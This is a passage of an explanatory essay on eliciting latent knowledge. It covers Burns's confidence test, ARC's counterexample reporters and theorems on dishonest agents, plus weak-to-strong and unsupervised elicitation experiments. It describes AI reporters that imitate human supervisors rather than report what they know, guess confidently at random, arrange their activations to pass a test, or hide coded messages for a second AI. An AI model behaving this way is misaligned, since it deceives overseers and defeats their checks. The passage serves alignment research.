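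The 2019 poll also covered other open questions. The table below shows the confidence for each, calculated as |2p − 1|, where p is the share who said yes and each "don't know" counts as half a yes. BPP is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly if it may toss coins and occasionally be wrong. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

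| Question | Experts: yes / no / don't know | Experts' confidence | Others: yes / no | Others' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does P equal NP? | 1 / 99 / 0% | 0.98 | 13 / 87% | 0.74 |
| Does P equal BPP? | 98 / 2 / 0% | 0.96 | 60 / 40% | 0.20 |
| Is graph isomorphism in P? | 70 / 23 / 7% | 0.47 | 40 / 60% | 0.20 |
| Is factoring whole numbers in P? | 31 / 62 / 7% | 0.31 | 35 / 65% | 0.30 |

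In the previous section's invented example, the model's own belief had an average confidence of 0.82. A feature for "the share of experts who would say yes" would exceed that on the first two questions. So the test can select the wrong feature, not just end in a tie. If a careful model gives P ≠ NP a probability of 0.9, its confidence is 0.8, and the test selects the experts' 0.98 instead.

These are shares of votes, though, not probabilities. If a hundred experts were each 80% sure of the same answer, all of them would vote for it. A feature for their votes would have a confidence of 1, but one for their average degree of belief would have 0.6. In the poll, two people who voted "no" expressed different degrees of certainty in their comments. Lance Fortnow compared people who think P equals NP to people who think Elvis is alive, while Dmytro Taranovsky saw "substantial uncertainty".

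Gasarch also asked people who thought that P and NP differ to imagine three eminent experts knocking on their door at 3 a.m., telling them that someone had resolved the problem, and rushing off without saying which way. He asked what they would then think the answer was. Of 89 people, 17 switched to P = NP, and Gasarch would have switched too, so none of them had been certain that the two differ. His reason was that a single clever algorithm could prove them equal overnight, whereas a proof that they differ seemed a long way off.

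The form of a question can also add confidence. In Gasarch's 2002 poll, 22% answered "don't know". In 2019 nobody did, and Gasarch suspected that people felt obliged to choose because the online form offered only "yes" and "no". The contrast pairs in CCS offer the same two answers. If a model represents which answer an expert would pick, that feature could indicate more confidence than the experts have.

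Burns's defence, that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion, still helps. The poll contains one such question, about what would follow if quantum computers could solve a certain hard problem quickly, and respondents split 40 to 40 on it. But it matters whose opinion the researchers consult. On P and BPP, most respondents leaned only slightly, while the experts nearly all agreed. On graph isomorphism, the two groups leaned in opposite directions. Finding a question nobody has asked before is not enough either, because an expert may form a strong hunch within minutes of hearing it, and a model that imitates experts well could predict that hunch.

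A reporter that simulates experts would often be right. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) notes that people correctly guessed the answers to many mathematical problems long before anyone proved them. Such a reporter is harder to catch because it is wrong only where the experts are.

Imitating experts can also produce too much doubt. Suppose a model has worked out that graph isomorphism is in P. A reporter that copies the experts would still put the probability at about 70%. If the search has found both features, the confidence test should pick the right one. But if it has found only the experts' feature, the researchers will see an uncertain result and may conclude that the model doesn't know. An uncertain result can therefore mean either that the model doesn't know or that the search has missed what it knows. If the question is whether a new drug is safe, missing what the model knows could harm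 patients.

### Reasoning better than people, but in people's terms

Christiano and colleagues arrived at a more capable bad reporter while trying to improve the labels. In the SmartVault, the person who watches the video can miss tampering. They therefore considered having someone else operate the vault, try to fool the watcher, and then label the result, since the operator knows what they did.

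Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The watcher thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the watcher gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

But another reporter also gets it right, by checking for all one hundred. It reasons with the same concepts as a person, but more thoroughly, and draws the best conclusions it can from the evidence. This *human-style reporter* recognises any attack a person could have devised, unless the predictor missed it. The direct translator misses those attacks too, so no example in the training data favours the honest reporter over this one any more.

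The two reporters give different answers when the AI knows something that human concepts leave out. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human-style reporter checks its hundred weaknesses, finds nothing and answers with great confidence that the diamond is safe.

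This reporter is hard to detect with the confidence test because most of its confidence is well founded. For example, no person can settle a mathematical question whose answer follows from a very long argument in familiar terms, but the human-style reporter can, and it is as confident and correct as the direct translator. Researchers who test with such questions see two confident features that agree, so they cannot tell which one would detect the transistor attack.

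Christiano and colleagues also consider having people extend their own concepts, using AI assistants to speed up science so that the operator understands more and can label more. Even if the assistants are honest, they may need too much computation. Training a network to predict protein shapes, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that needs only a little more computation than training the AI without it. Within that limit, science may never catch up with what the predictor has learned, and a reporter limited to the best human-style science available would still miss some attacks.

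A more speculative plan, imitative generalization, is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. But the best picture might contain only some unfamiliar kind of particle, with no variable for "diamond". People could then use it to predict the video and still not know how to answer the question they care about. Christiano and colleagues call this difficulty *ontology mismatch*.

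Some entrants in a prize contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022 suggested extrapolating from a series of judges. H(1) is an ordinary human judge, H(2) is more careful and has more time, and so on, towards judges who are always right. The hope was that a model trained on the first N judges would carry on to the truth. ARC replied in *ELK prize results* that the model may instead learn to imitate some later judge H(M), who is better than all the judges in training but still misses some tampering. Labelling each judgment with its judge's number n doesn't remove the problem, because the model might then learn what judge n would say for each n that people could actually produce, and do something useless for the rest.

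A participant in an online discussion of ELK gave the general form of this reply to ideas such as asking a model to respond as a person with an IQ of 1400 would. The argument defines an upper-bound net, the Bayes net that contains all the understanding people could ever gain from every trick for extending human understanding. The predictor's own net came from a different process, so it may hold some knowledge that the upper-bound net lacks. If a reporter reasons with the upper-bound net, then by assumption people cannot make a training example that this reporter gets wrong and the direct translator gets right.

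The conclusion follows from the definition of the upper bound, so the argument depends on whether the predictor has knowledge left over. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know whether it does. They think language models may mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't located yet, but that part of the models' thinking may also be quite alien and have no short explanation.

One advantage of the confidence test over training on labels is that it needs no correct answers, only questions on which the human-style reporter is unsure. Such questions should exist if the model does have knowledge of its own. Suppose the question is which of two shapes a newly designed protein will take, and reasoning in human terms helps little. The human-style reporter would stay near 50/50 because it lacks the information, while a network that is good at predicting protein shapes could be confident.

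### Picking a world at random

If two situations produce identical video, the human simulator has to give the same answers in both, while the direct translator's answers can differ. Other entrants in ARC's contest therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state.

The Alignment Research Center responded by describing a reporter whose answers vary but carry no extra information about the truth. It works out how likely a person who saw the video would consider each possible state of the world. It then picks one of those states, using the predictor's internal numbers as a source of randomness, and answers every question as if that state were real.

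For example, if a person would put the chance of theft at 10%, the *random-seed reporter* might look at the last digit of some activation and answer "stolen" if the digit is 9 and "safe" otherwise. When asked where the thief is now, it will give another firm answer that is consistent with the first.

On training questions, where people are sure, every state they consider possible gives the same answer, so the reporter makes no mistakes. Elsewhere, suppose that a person would give "yes" a probability of p and that people are well calibrated. The reporter answers "yes" with probability p whether or not "yes" is true, so

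chance of being right = p² + (1 − p)².

The reporter is right half the time when p = 0.5 and 82% of the time when p = 0.9, which is less than the 90% from always giving the likelier answer. But the reporter's confidence is 1 on every question. On the ten invented questions of the previous section, its confidence would average 1.00, compared with 0.82 for the model's own belief, so the test would select the reporter that is guessing. CCS would also select it, because its loss would be zero, compared with about 0.02 for the model's own belief. Checking more rules of logic wouldn't help much, because the reporter describes one coherent world, in which "Q" is true whenever "P" and "P implies Q" are.

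One of the winning proposals was to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. This would catch a guesser whose answers depend on the last digit of an activation, but it might also penalise an honest reporter. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, a small change to its state, such as adding the word "not", can greatly change the world it describes.

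Another idea was to discourage random answers by rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. But the two systems could settle on a code, with the reporter answering the questions people are unsure about in whatever way spells out the message. With twenty yes-or-no questions it could send about a million different messages, and people couldn't tell that any of the answers were wrong. Requiring the answers to be consistent with each other would rule out many such codes. ARC replied that some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, have so little to do with anything else that the reporter can give any answer about them without contradicting itself. Researchers can avoid questions obviously unrelated to the task, but tampering itself leaves many details that people can't determine from the video.

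The proposals closest to Burns's test aimed to detect a human simulator from the information it contains about human uncertainty. A reporter that works by modelling people should contain information about them, including how they answer when unsure and how unsure they say they are. Researchers could train a second model to predict these things from the reporter's activations. If its predictions are unusually accurate, the reporter is probably a simulator.

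ARC's counterexample is a scrambled simulator. Cryptographers study ways to rewrite a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can work out how it produces them. A simulator scrambled this way answers as a person would, but its activations don't help anyone predict people. Unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. And if simulating a person is much simpler than honest translation, a scrambled simulator may still be simpler than an honest translator. So finding no trace of human doubt in a reporter doesn't show that it is honest.

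This last counterexample threatens Burns's test less than it threatens the proposals it was raised against. Those proposals would penalise recognisable simulators during training, and so favour scrambled ones, whereas Burns would examine a finished model. A scrambled simulator would also still give a person's answers, so its answers would be uncertain wherever people are unsure. The test could reject it on that basis without anyone having to work out how it operates.

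### Which pairs the test separates

The next table compares the reporters on four kinds of question. No person can settle any of these questions, but the predictor knows the answers. "Separated" means that the test can distinguish the reporter from the direct translator, which is confident and right on all four kinds.

| Reporter | Nobody has an opinion, but a very long argument in human terms would settle it | Experts lean strongly, as on P and NP | Human concepts don't help, and people know that they are in the dark | Human concepts don't help, and everything looks normal, as in the transistor attack |
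|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert simulator | unsure: separated | confident: not separated | unsure: separated | confident and wrong: not separated |
| Human-style reporter | confident and right: not separated | confident and right, if an argument in human terms settles it: not separated | unsure: separated | confident and wrong: not separated |
| Random-seed reporter | confident and arbitrary: not separated | confident, usually agrees with the experts: not separated | confident and arbitrary: not separated | confident and nearly always wrong: not separated |

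The third kind of question, such as the one about the protein, is the best for the test, but it is hard to recognise. People know when they can't answer a question themselves, but they can't easily tell whether a much better reasoner with the same concepts could. If it could, the question belongs in the first column, where the human-style reporter passes.

The test cannot distinguish honest reporting from imitation in cases like the transistor attack, where people most need help. Researchers would have to select a feature using questions of the third kind and trust it on questions of the fourth. ARC's contest produced a reason to doubt that this would always work. A predictor may have more than one way of predicting the world. When it acquires a new one, extending an honest reporter to cover it could be harder than adding a human simulator for that part alone. The resulting reporter would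 translate honestly where the predictor uses one kind of representation and imitate people where it uses the other, so it could pass the test on proteins but still fail to report honestly on transistors.

### What the 2026 theorems prove

ARC's counterexamples are informal stories. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of the argument into mathematics.

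They describe the AI's situation with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net that also has a node for the AI's decision and one for the reward. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the AI can see that variable when it answers. They treat a change of circumstances, such as a move from ordinary computer code to code written to deceive, as a change in the probabilities of some variables. An agent is *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest expected reward under every such change.

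Their definition of honesty concerns the agent's best guess. If the question is about a variable Y and the agent sees evidence e, then the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | e) ≥ P(Y = y′ | e) for every other value y′,

where P is the agent's own probability. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for a capable enough agent whose evidence is sufficient to identify the right answer. People could then get honesty by rewarding truth, if only they could always see what is true.

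Their example is an AI that judges whether pieces of code are correct. It earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches a human engineer's best guess. The engineer can judge the training code but would miss subtle faults in code written to hide them. One possible agent reports whether it believes the code is correct, while another, the *evaluation simulator*, reports what the engineer would conclude.

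The first of the two main theorems is about imperfect labels. If the engineer's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, then every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is the evaluation simulator. For example, if the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of timing fault, an honest agent loses a point whenever it reports one, so it can't earn the highest possible reward. This sharpens the ELK report's point about labelling errors. It is consistent with the report's estimate that very rare errors may be harmless, because the theorem describes an agent that has already learned to exploit every regularity in the rewards, and training may stop well before that.

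The second theorem assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is *indifferent* among all agents that are robustly capable in the training circumstances, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The theorem concerns methods that are indifferent between agents that earn the same rewards. Such a method could produce either an honest or a dishonest agent, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't establish the probability of failure. It would still hold if a dishonest agent appeared once in a million attempts.

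Some of the assumptions favour the developers. The agent and the developers share the same set of variables, so the theorems exclude ontology mismatch, and the problem arises even when both use the same concepts. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the engineer has a correct model of the world, which they call overly optimistic. In that setting, the engineer makes mistakes only because some of the facts can't be observed.

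Other assumptions also limit the results. Questions concern only the value of a variable, and the agent never misperceives what it sees. The first theorem and the one about truth and honesty hold for "almost all" environments in which the agent makes one decision, its answer affects only its reward, and the best way of answering depends on the circumstances.

The second theorem doesn't cover two kinds of method. The first is training that isn't indifferent, because it favours simpler or faster agents or has some other tendency that happens to favour honest ones. The second is any method that looks inside the model, because the theorem covers only feedback that depends solely on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to provide a different kind of feedback. CCS and the confidence test both read activations, so the theorem doesn't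 apply to them. The confidence test would also be hard to represent in the theorem's framework, where an honest agent gives its best guess without a probability and so answers "correct" whether it is 51% or 99% sure.

### The reply from typical cases

Burns did not try to meet ARC's standard. His post takes a "non-worst-case" view, which allows a method to rely on regularities that neural networks happen to have, even if nobody can prove that they must have them. If networks usually store meaningful features in a simple form, a method can use this, and a breaker who imagines a network without the regularity hasn't shown much about real networks.

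A commenter objected that a method relying on accidental regularities probably can't withstand optimization. If developers trained a model until it passed the test, or if the model arranged its own activations to pass, then passing could become uninformative. Burns agreed that the proposal as it stood had this limit. He thought solving the easier problem would still teach researchers a lot and, even without such training, could give people something like a trustworthy superhuman adviser.

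Another reason for optimism is Christiano's own hypothesis that honest reporting is the simpler solution, in which case training would tend to find it without having to rule out every alternative. The ELK report gives a preliminary argument for this. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor. That looks like less to learn, so a penalty on complexity might favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues reply that the human model has a fixed size, while the predictor can keep growing. If the predictor represents a room as a vast collection of atoms or fields, even the question of how many people are present could need a long translation.

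Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising slow reporters. A simulator has to think through the evidence as a person would each time, but a translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. This advantage might even grow as the predictor grows. It disappears if the training questions need only easy reasoning, because imitating a person then takes little computation, while a translator may have to consult a great many of the predictor's variables. They could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make honesty faster, and they left this open for further work.

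ARC's pessimism is more a research policy than a forecast. In his comments on Burns's post, Christiano wrote that what would have to happen for all the approaches in the ELK report to fail "just seems kind of crazy", but he focused on those failures as a choice of method. His expectations were therefore closer to Burns's than their different standards of proof suggest, and a reader can accept every counterexample in this section and still think that most of them will never occur.

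These dishonest reporters are not equally likely. The confidence test looks for features that a language model already computes, so a dishonest feature will be there only if computing it helps the model predict text. Computing expert opinion plainly helps, since experts write much of the text. Simulating a human-style reasoner is less certain to help, but the model in Burns's example has to predict articles that nobody has written yet, and some of those will report what scientists eventually work out with human concepts. Choosing a possible world at random doesn't help predict either kind of text. The search itself could still produce something like the random-seed reporter, because CCS rewards confidence and a linear probe has thousands of weights to adjust. With only ten questions to fit, some choice of weights will produce confident answers in almost any pattern.

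## The alternative: train on what people can check and rely on generalization

Developers could also skip the search inside the model and train it to answer honestly on questions people can check, relying on the honesty to carry over to questions people can't. Christiano worried about this plan in 2021 because a model that predicts people's answers would score just as well in training. The theoretical objections, including the impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues, show that training could produce such a model. How often it does depends on how neural networks *generalize*, meaning how they answer questions unlike the ones they trained on, which researchers can measure.

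Nobody can grade answers to questions that people cannot settle, so these experiments simulate human ignorance. Researchers choose questions with known answers, hide the answers from whoever supervises the training, and use those answers only to grade the result. The supervisor may be a person who lacks some skill, or a much smaller model. Many of the results below date from 2022 to 2024. The models are several generations old, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but researchers still use the experimental designs.

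### Grammar, definitions and tone

Christiano's own suggestion, from 2021, is to use a language model that has read a lot of English and French but few translations. Overseers who know only English train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar with a textbook and its answers about what words mean with a dictionary, but they can't judge tone, such as whether the writer is angry or sad. So they train the model on grammar and definitions, and bilingual graders then check its answers about tone.

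The model must have learned something about tone, because it predicts continuations well and angry passages continue differently from sad ones. The experiment tests whether the model *reports* what it knows on a topic where nobody trained it to. Christiano wanted to train on only two or three topics, not thousands, because the real problem also has few steps, from questions people answer quickly, to those that take careful thought, to those that take a very thorough analysis, to those people never get right.

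Christiano expected the simplest version to fail. The model might not even learn what sort of answer people want. Asked whether the writer is angry or sad, it might reply that *en colère* means "angry". Someone who knows no French can still see that this defines a phrase without answering the question. Christiano therefore added a second kind of training that rewards answers about tone for being plausible and consistent with one another. This rules out most bad answers, but a model can still do well either by reporting the tone or by bluffing convincingly. He hoped reporting would be easier to learn than bluffing.

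In the discussion that followed, another researcher put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The training permits every degree of inaccuracy between complete honesty and a coherent bluff. Christiano gave a strongly positive result roughly even odds, but he didn't think it would settle much. Honest explanations of French are common in the text these models learn from, and convincing bluffs about French are rare, so the model starts with a bias towards honesty that it wouldn't have on questions no person has answered. A cleaner test would use a model that plays StarCraft but has read nothing about it. Christiano also didn't expect a model like GPT-3 to tell people what they want to hear as a general policy. If it failed the French test, the cause would probably be something more mundane.

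### People between the model and the experts

The researcher who expected failure had more hope for using AI to make people better supervisors. If a model can lay out the arguments on both sides of a hard question, there may be few questions left that people never get right. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, proposed a way to test such methods, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end.

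Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 had learned from more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed posts. Cotra asked whether people without medical training or access to medical literature could get it to give only good advice. They would have to decide for themselves when they had succeeded, and doctors would then show them where they were wrong.

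Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions that range from high-school to professional level. QuALITY has questions about stories of some 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. For both tasks, participants could chat with an assistant from Anthropic that had 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was itself often wrong.

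| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined by a weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. They learned to trust it on facts but not on long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice in a new conversation so that one mistake wouldn't carry over into the next reply. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up.

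The experiment was small, with five participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each task for scoring too high without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), which left no room for the model to know more than those participants did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers of a superhuman model could not. They only talked to the model, and nobody trained it on the answers, so the experiment tested the quality of the supervision but not what a model would learn from it.

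When the combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims from the model because they sounded plausible. Mistakes of this kind would be a problem in training labels. According to the ELK argument, predictable errors lead training to reward the wrong reporter, and a model should be able to predict fairly easily which of its own claims people will believe.

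### A small model as the supervisor

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the people with a small model. Burns had by then joined OpenAI, so the group could use a series of models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

They first train a small model on correct answers to half of a set of questions, and have it label the other half. A large pretrained model, the *student*, then trains on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gives a *ceiling* for what the student could do. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means that the student turns out more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measure it as

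performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen the correct answers scores 1.

One of their smaller experiments provides a worked example. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, correctly identified 56.6% of a set of photographs. The student was built on a vision model that had learned from images without any labels. It reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from correct ones, so it recovered

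(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42% of the gap.

A second vision model reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so it recovered 58% of the gap. The share recovered measures how much of a student's ability the labels brought out, so a student that recovers more can still give worse answers.

The main experiments used chess puzzles, 22 collections of yes-or-no language questions, and the comparisons of answers that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT.

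| Task | Gap recovered by simply training on the weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | more than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | an extra loss that rewards confidence |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | going through models of intermediate size, each one labelling for the next |
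| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | first training the student to predict the text of the answers, without the human preferences |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, even though the training rewarded them only for giving the supervisor's answers. The weakest result was on reward modelling, the only one of the tasks that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

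The extra loss for language questions, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss, lets the student disagree. In ordinary training the target for each question is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "true". The new target mixes in the student's own verdict:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's verdict.

The verdict is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold moves so that half of the questions in each batch count as "true", because half of the questions are in fact true. The weight α starts at 0 so that the student first learns from the supervisor what the task is. It then rises to as much as 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

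Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training would pull the student's probability down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly instead. Like the confidence loss in CCS, this loss rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, so it should help only where the student's own answers are mostly better than the supervisor's.

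They evidently were on the language questions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, and on a few of the collections it did little or made results worse.

### Which mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues took seriously the possibility that their own method could fail by producing a human simulator. In their setup, the equivalent is a student that learns to predict how the small model would answer. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would do exactly this and recover none of the gap.

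The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if both gave some of the same wrong answers. (If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student gives the same answer on 80, they share at least 10 mistakes.) When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes before it had seen all the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language questions, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

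Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller students did, though they had more capacity to copy them. This looks encouraging for the plan, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may be peculiar to their setup, in which the supervisors were small language models. Pretraining had not taught the students to predict such models. It does teach models to predict people, so a superhuman model would already be very good at predicting its human supervisors before they began training it, and copying them might then be the easy option.

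So they varied how easy the errors were to copy. In one test, the supervisor was a probe that used only some of the features available to its student, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The student was little more accurate than the supervisor. In another test, they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, which no student could predict, and the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

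The most extreme test ended each prompt with the supervisor's answer, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so a student could imitate its supervisor by copying that answer. On average, the students recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original prompts. With the confidence loss, they recovered 4.6%, with wide variation between tasks, compared with about 80% on the original prompts.

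Real students would have to work out what a person thinks, which is harder than reading it, so the true figure for human supervision presumably lies between those extremes. But the result shows that the confidence loss, which looked so effective, depends a lot on imitation being difficult. Burns and colleagues also worry that the models had probably seen many of these tasks, or similar ones, in human writing. Knowledge that appears in no human text may be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment is somewhat reassuring because that student had never seen any labels.

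### From easy questions to hard ones

Weak labels contain errors throughout. Developers could instead train a model only on easy questions, where people's labels are reliable, and then use it on hard ones. If the model does well on the hard questions, researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. Training only on easy questions removes the reward for copying people's errors, but a human simulator would still fit the easy labels perfectly.

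In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by seven measures of difficulty, six of them human measures such as school grade. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Hase and colleagues argue that developers may do better to collect easy questions even if they care only about hard ones, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes.

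Burns and colleagues found weaker generalization in chess. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without this training, or slightly worse. The two results may not conflict, since school-science questions and chess puzzles are hard in different ways. Both studies used only questions with known answers. A model can do as well on a science question for older pupils by imitating a knowledgeable person as by answering honestly, so success there doesn't show which it is doing.

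Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tried to separate them, with discouraging results. They trained reward models built on Meta's LLaMA to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested the models on a different kind of instruction, using 69 pairs of training and test sets. At first the models seemed to generalize well. One trained only on Python programming was right on 84% of questions about American history.

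But many of these reward models had learned to score responses by how much they resemble what people write on the internet, rather than by whether they follow the instruction. The response that follows the instruction is usually also the more natural one, so Clymer and colleagues wrote examples where it isn't. In a simplified example, the user asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that capitals would earn $100. A person who wanted the money might answer "DOG", which breaks the instruction. Reward models often failed on examples of this type, partly because they scored text higher when the underlying model could easily predict it.

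This is imitation of a typical writer, which is cruder than simulating the particular person who checks the answers. But it shows that a model trained on correct labels can learn to judge something other than correctness, and that testing it on very different subjects may not reveal this. Methods that read the model's internal representations did better than ordinary training, but on 6 of the 15 hardest pairs they scored close to chance or below it. The models were small ones from 2023. A later section covers newer stress tests of easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods.

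### Labels from the model itself

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses no human labels. Burns is a coauthor, and the paper's method, *internal coherence maximization*, is in some ways a successor to CCS. Like CCS, it looks for a consistent way to sort statements into true and false, but it does so without reading activations. It searches for a set of labels that are coherent according to the model, then trains the model on them.

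A good set of labels has two properties. Each label should be easy for the model to guess from all the others, and the labels shouldn't contradict each other. The score is

U = α × Σ log P(label i | question i, all other labelled questions) − number of contradictions,

where P is the pretrained model's probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. Take a pile of solutions to maths problems. If the labels follow mathematical correctness, a model that sees all but one of them can work out the rule and predict the last. If they are random, it can't. Labelling everything "true" would also be very predictable, which is why contradictions count against a set: two different answers to the same problem can't both be true.

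Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. At each step, it picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. The search keeps the change if it raises the score. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, with a chance that shrinks as the search goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck after a bad start.

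With Llama 3 models, Wen and colleagues' method performed as well as training on correct labels, both for maths solutions and for TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. It did better than training on crowd workers' labels at judging which response is more helpful and harmless. The results were good enough to make the researchers suspicious, so they copied the questions into a new file without the labels and ran everything again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

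In the most relevant experiment, the model does better than people. The task is to say which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs. The model trained on its own coherent labels was right on about 80%, the same as when it was trained on the true labels. Prompting it with labels from the annotators, only 53.8% of which were right, did not bring out this ability.

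Labeling the pairs by which post readers would think a man wrote is also coherent, but a method that did this should have scored near 60%. So the unsupervised method found the truth rather than the human guess, on a question where people did only a little better than chance. Burns's proposal depends on results like this, and researchers could confirm this one only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

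This task is still some way from a question beyond human competence. The evidence was in the posts themselves, and learning how men and women tend to write helps a model predict text. Ordinary readers had only weak opinions, so the search did not have to reject a strong human error. In the transistor attack from the ELK report, people would confidently agree on a wrong answer, and labels that matched their answer would be very predictable. The score does not favor the truth over a shared mistake that the model can predict equally well.

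The method returns whichever concept is most prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, defining the "better" poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this invented preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

They also tried the method on a commercial scale, using the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train an assistant. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about the same on average as one based on human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. So training without human labels is practical, at least for qualities that the model already understands from human writing.

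### When students correct their supervisors

Theorists have tried since at least 2024 to work out when a student model corrects its supervisor's errors and when it inherits them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors. The student is limited mainly when the supervisor is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, or when training runs so long that the student fits the supervisor's mistakes.

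Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can beat its teacher without being a stronger model. They study linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Teacher and student are the same kind of model and train in the same way until they fit their data perfectly, but the student trains only on m examples labelled by the teacher. The student beats the teacher exactly when m falls in a certain range, which can have a gap in the middle. With too few examples the student learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the teacher, including its noise. In between, the shortage of data filters out noise. In some conditions the range extends all the way up to the number of inputs.

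If the student has more features than the teacher, the filter is whichever is scarcer, the examples or the features. When features are scarce, more labels help. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 experimental study by Busbridge and colleagues in which language models also lost their advantage over the teacher after training on enough of its labels. This suggests that collecting more human labels could at some point make a model less truthful, if the model then fits people's beliefs more closely. However, the theory covers random noise in the teacher's data, and shared human misconceptions are not random.

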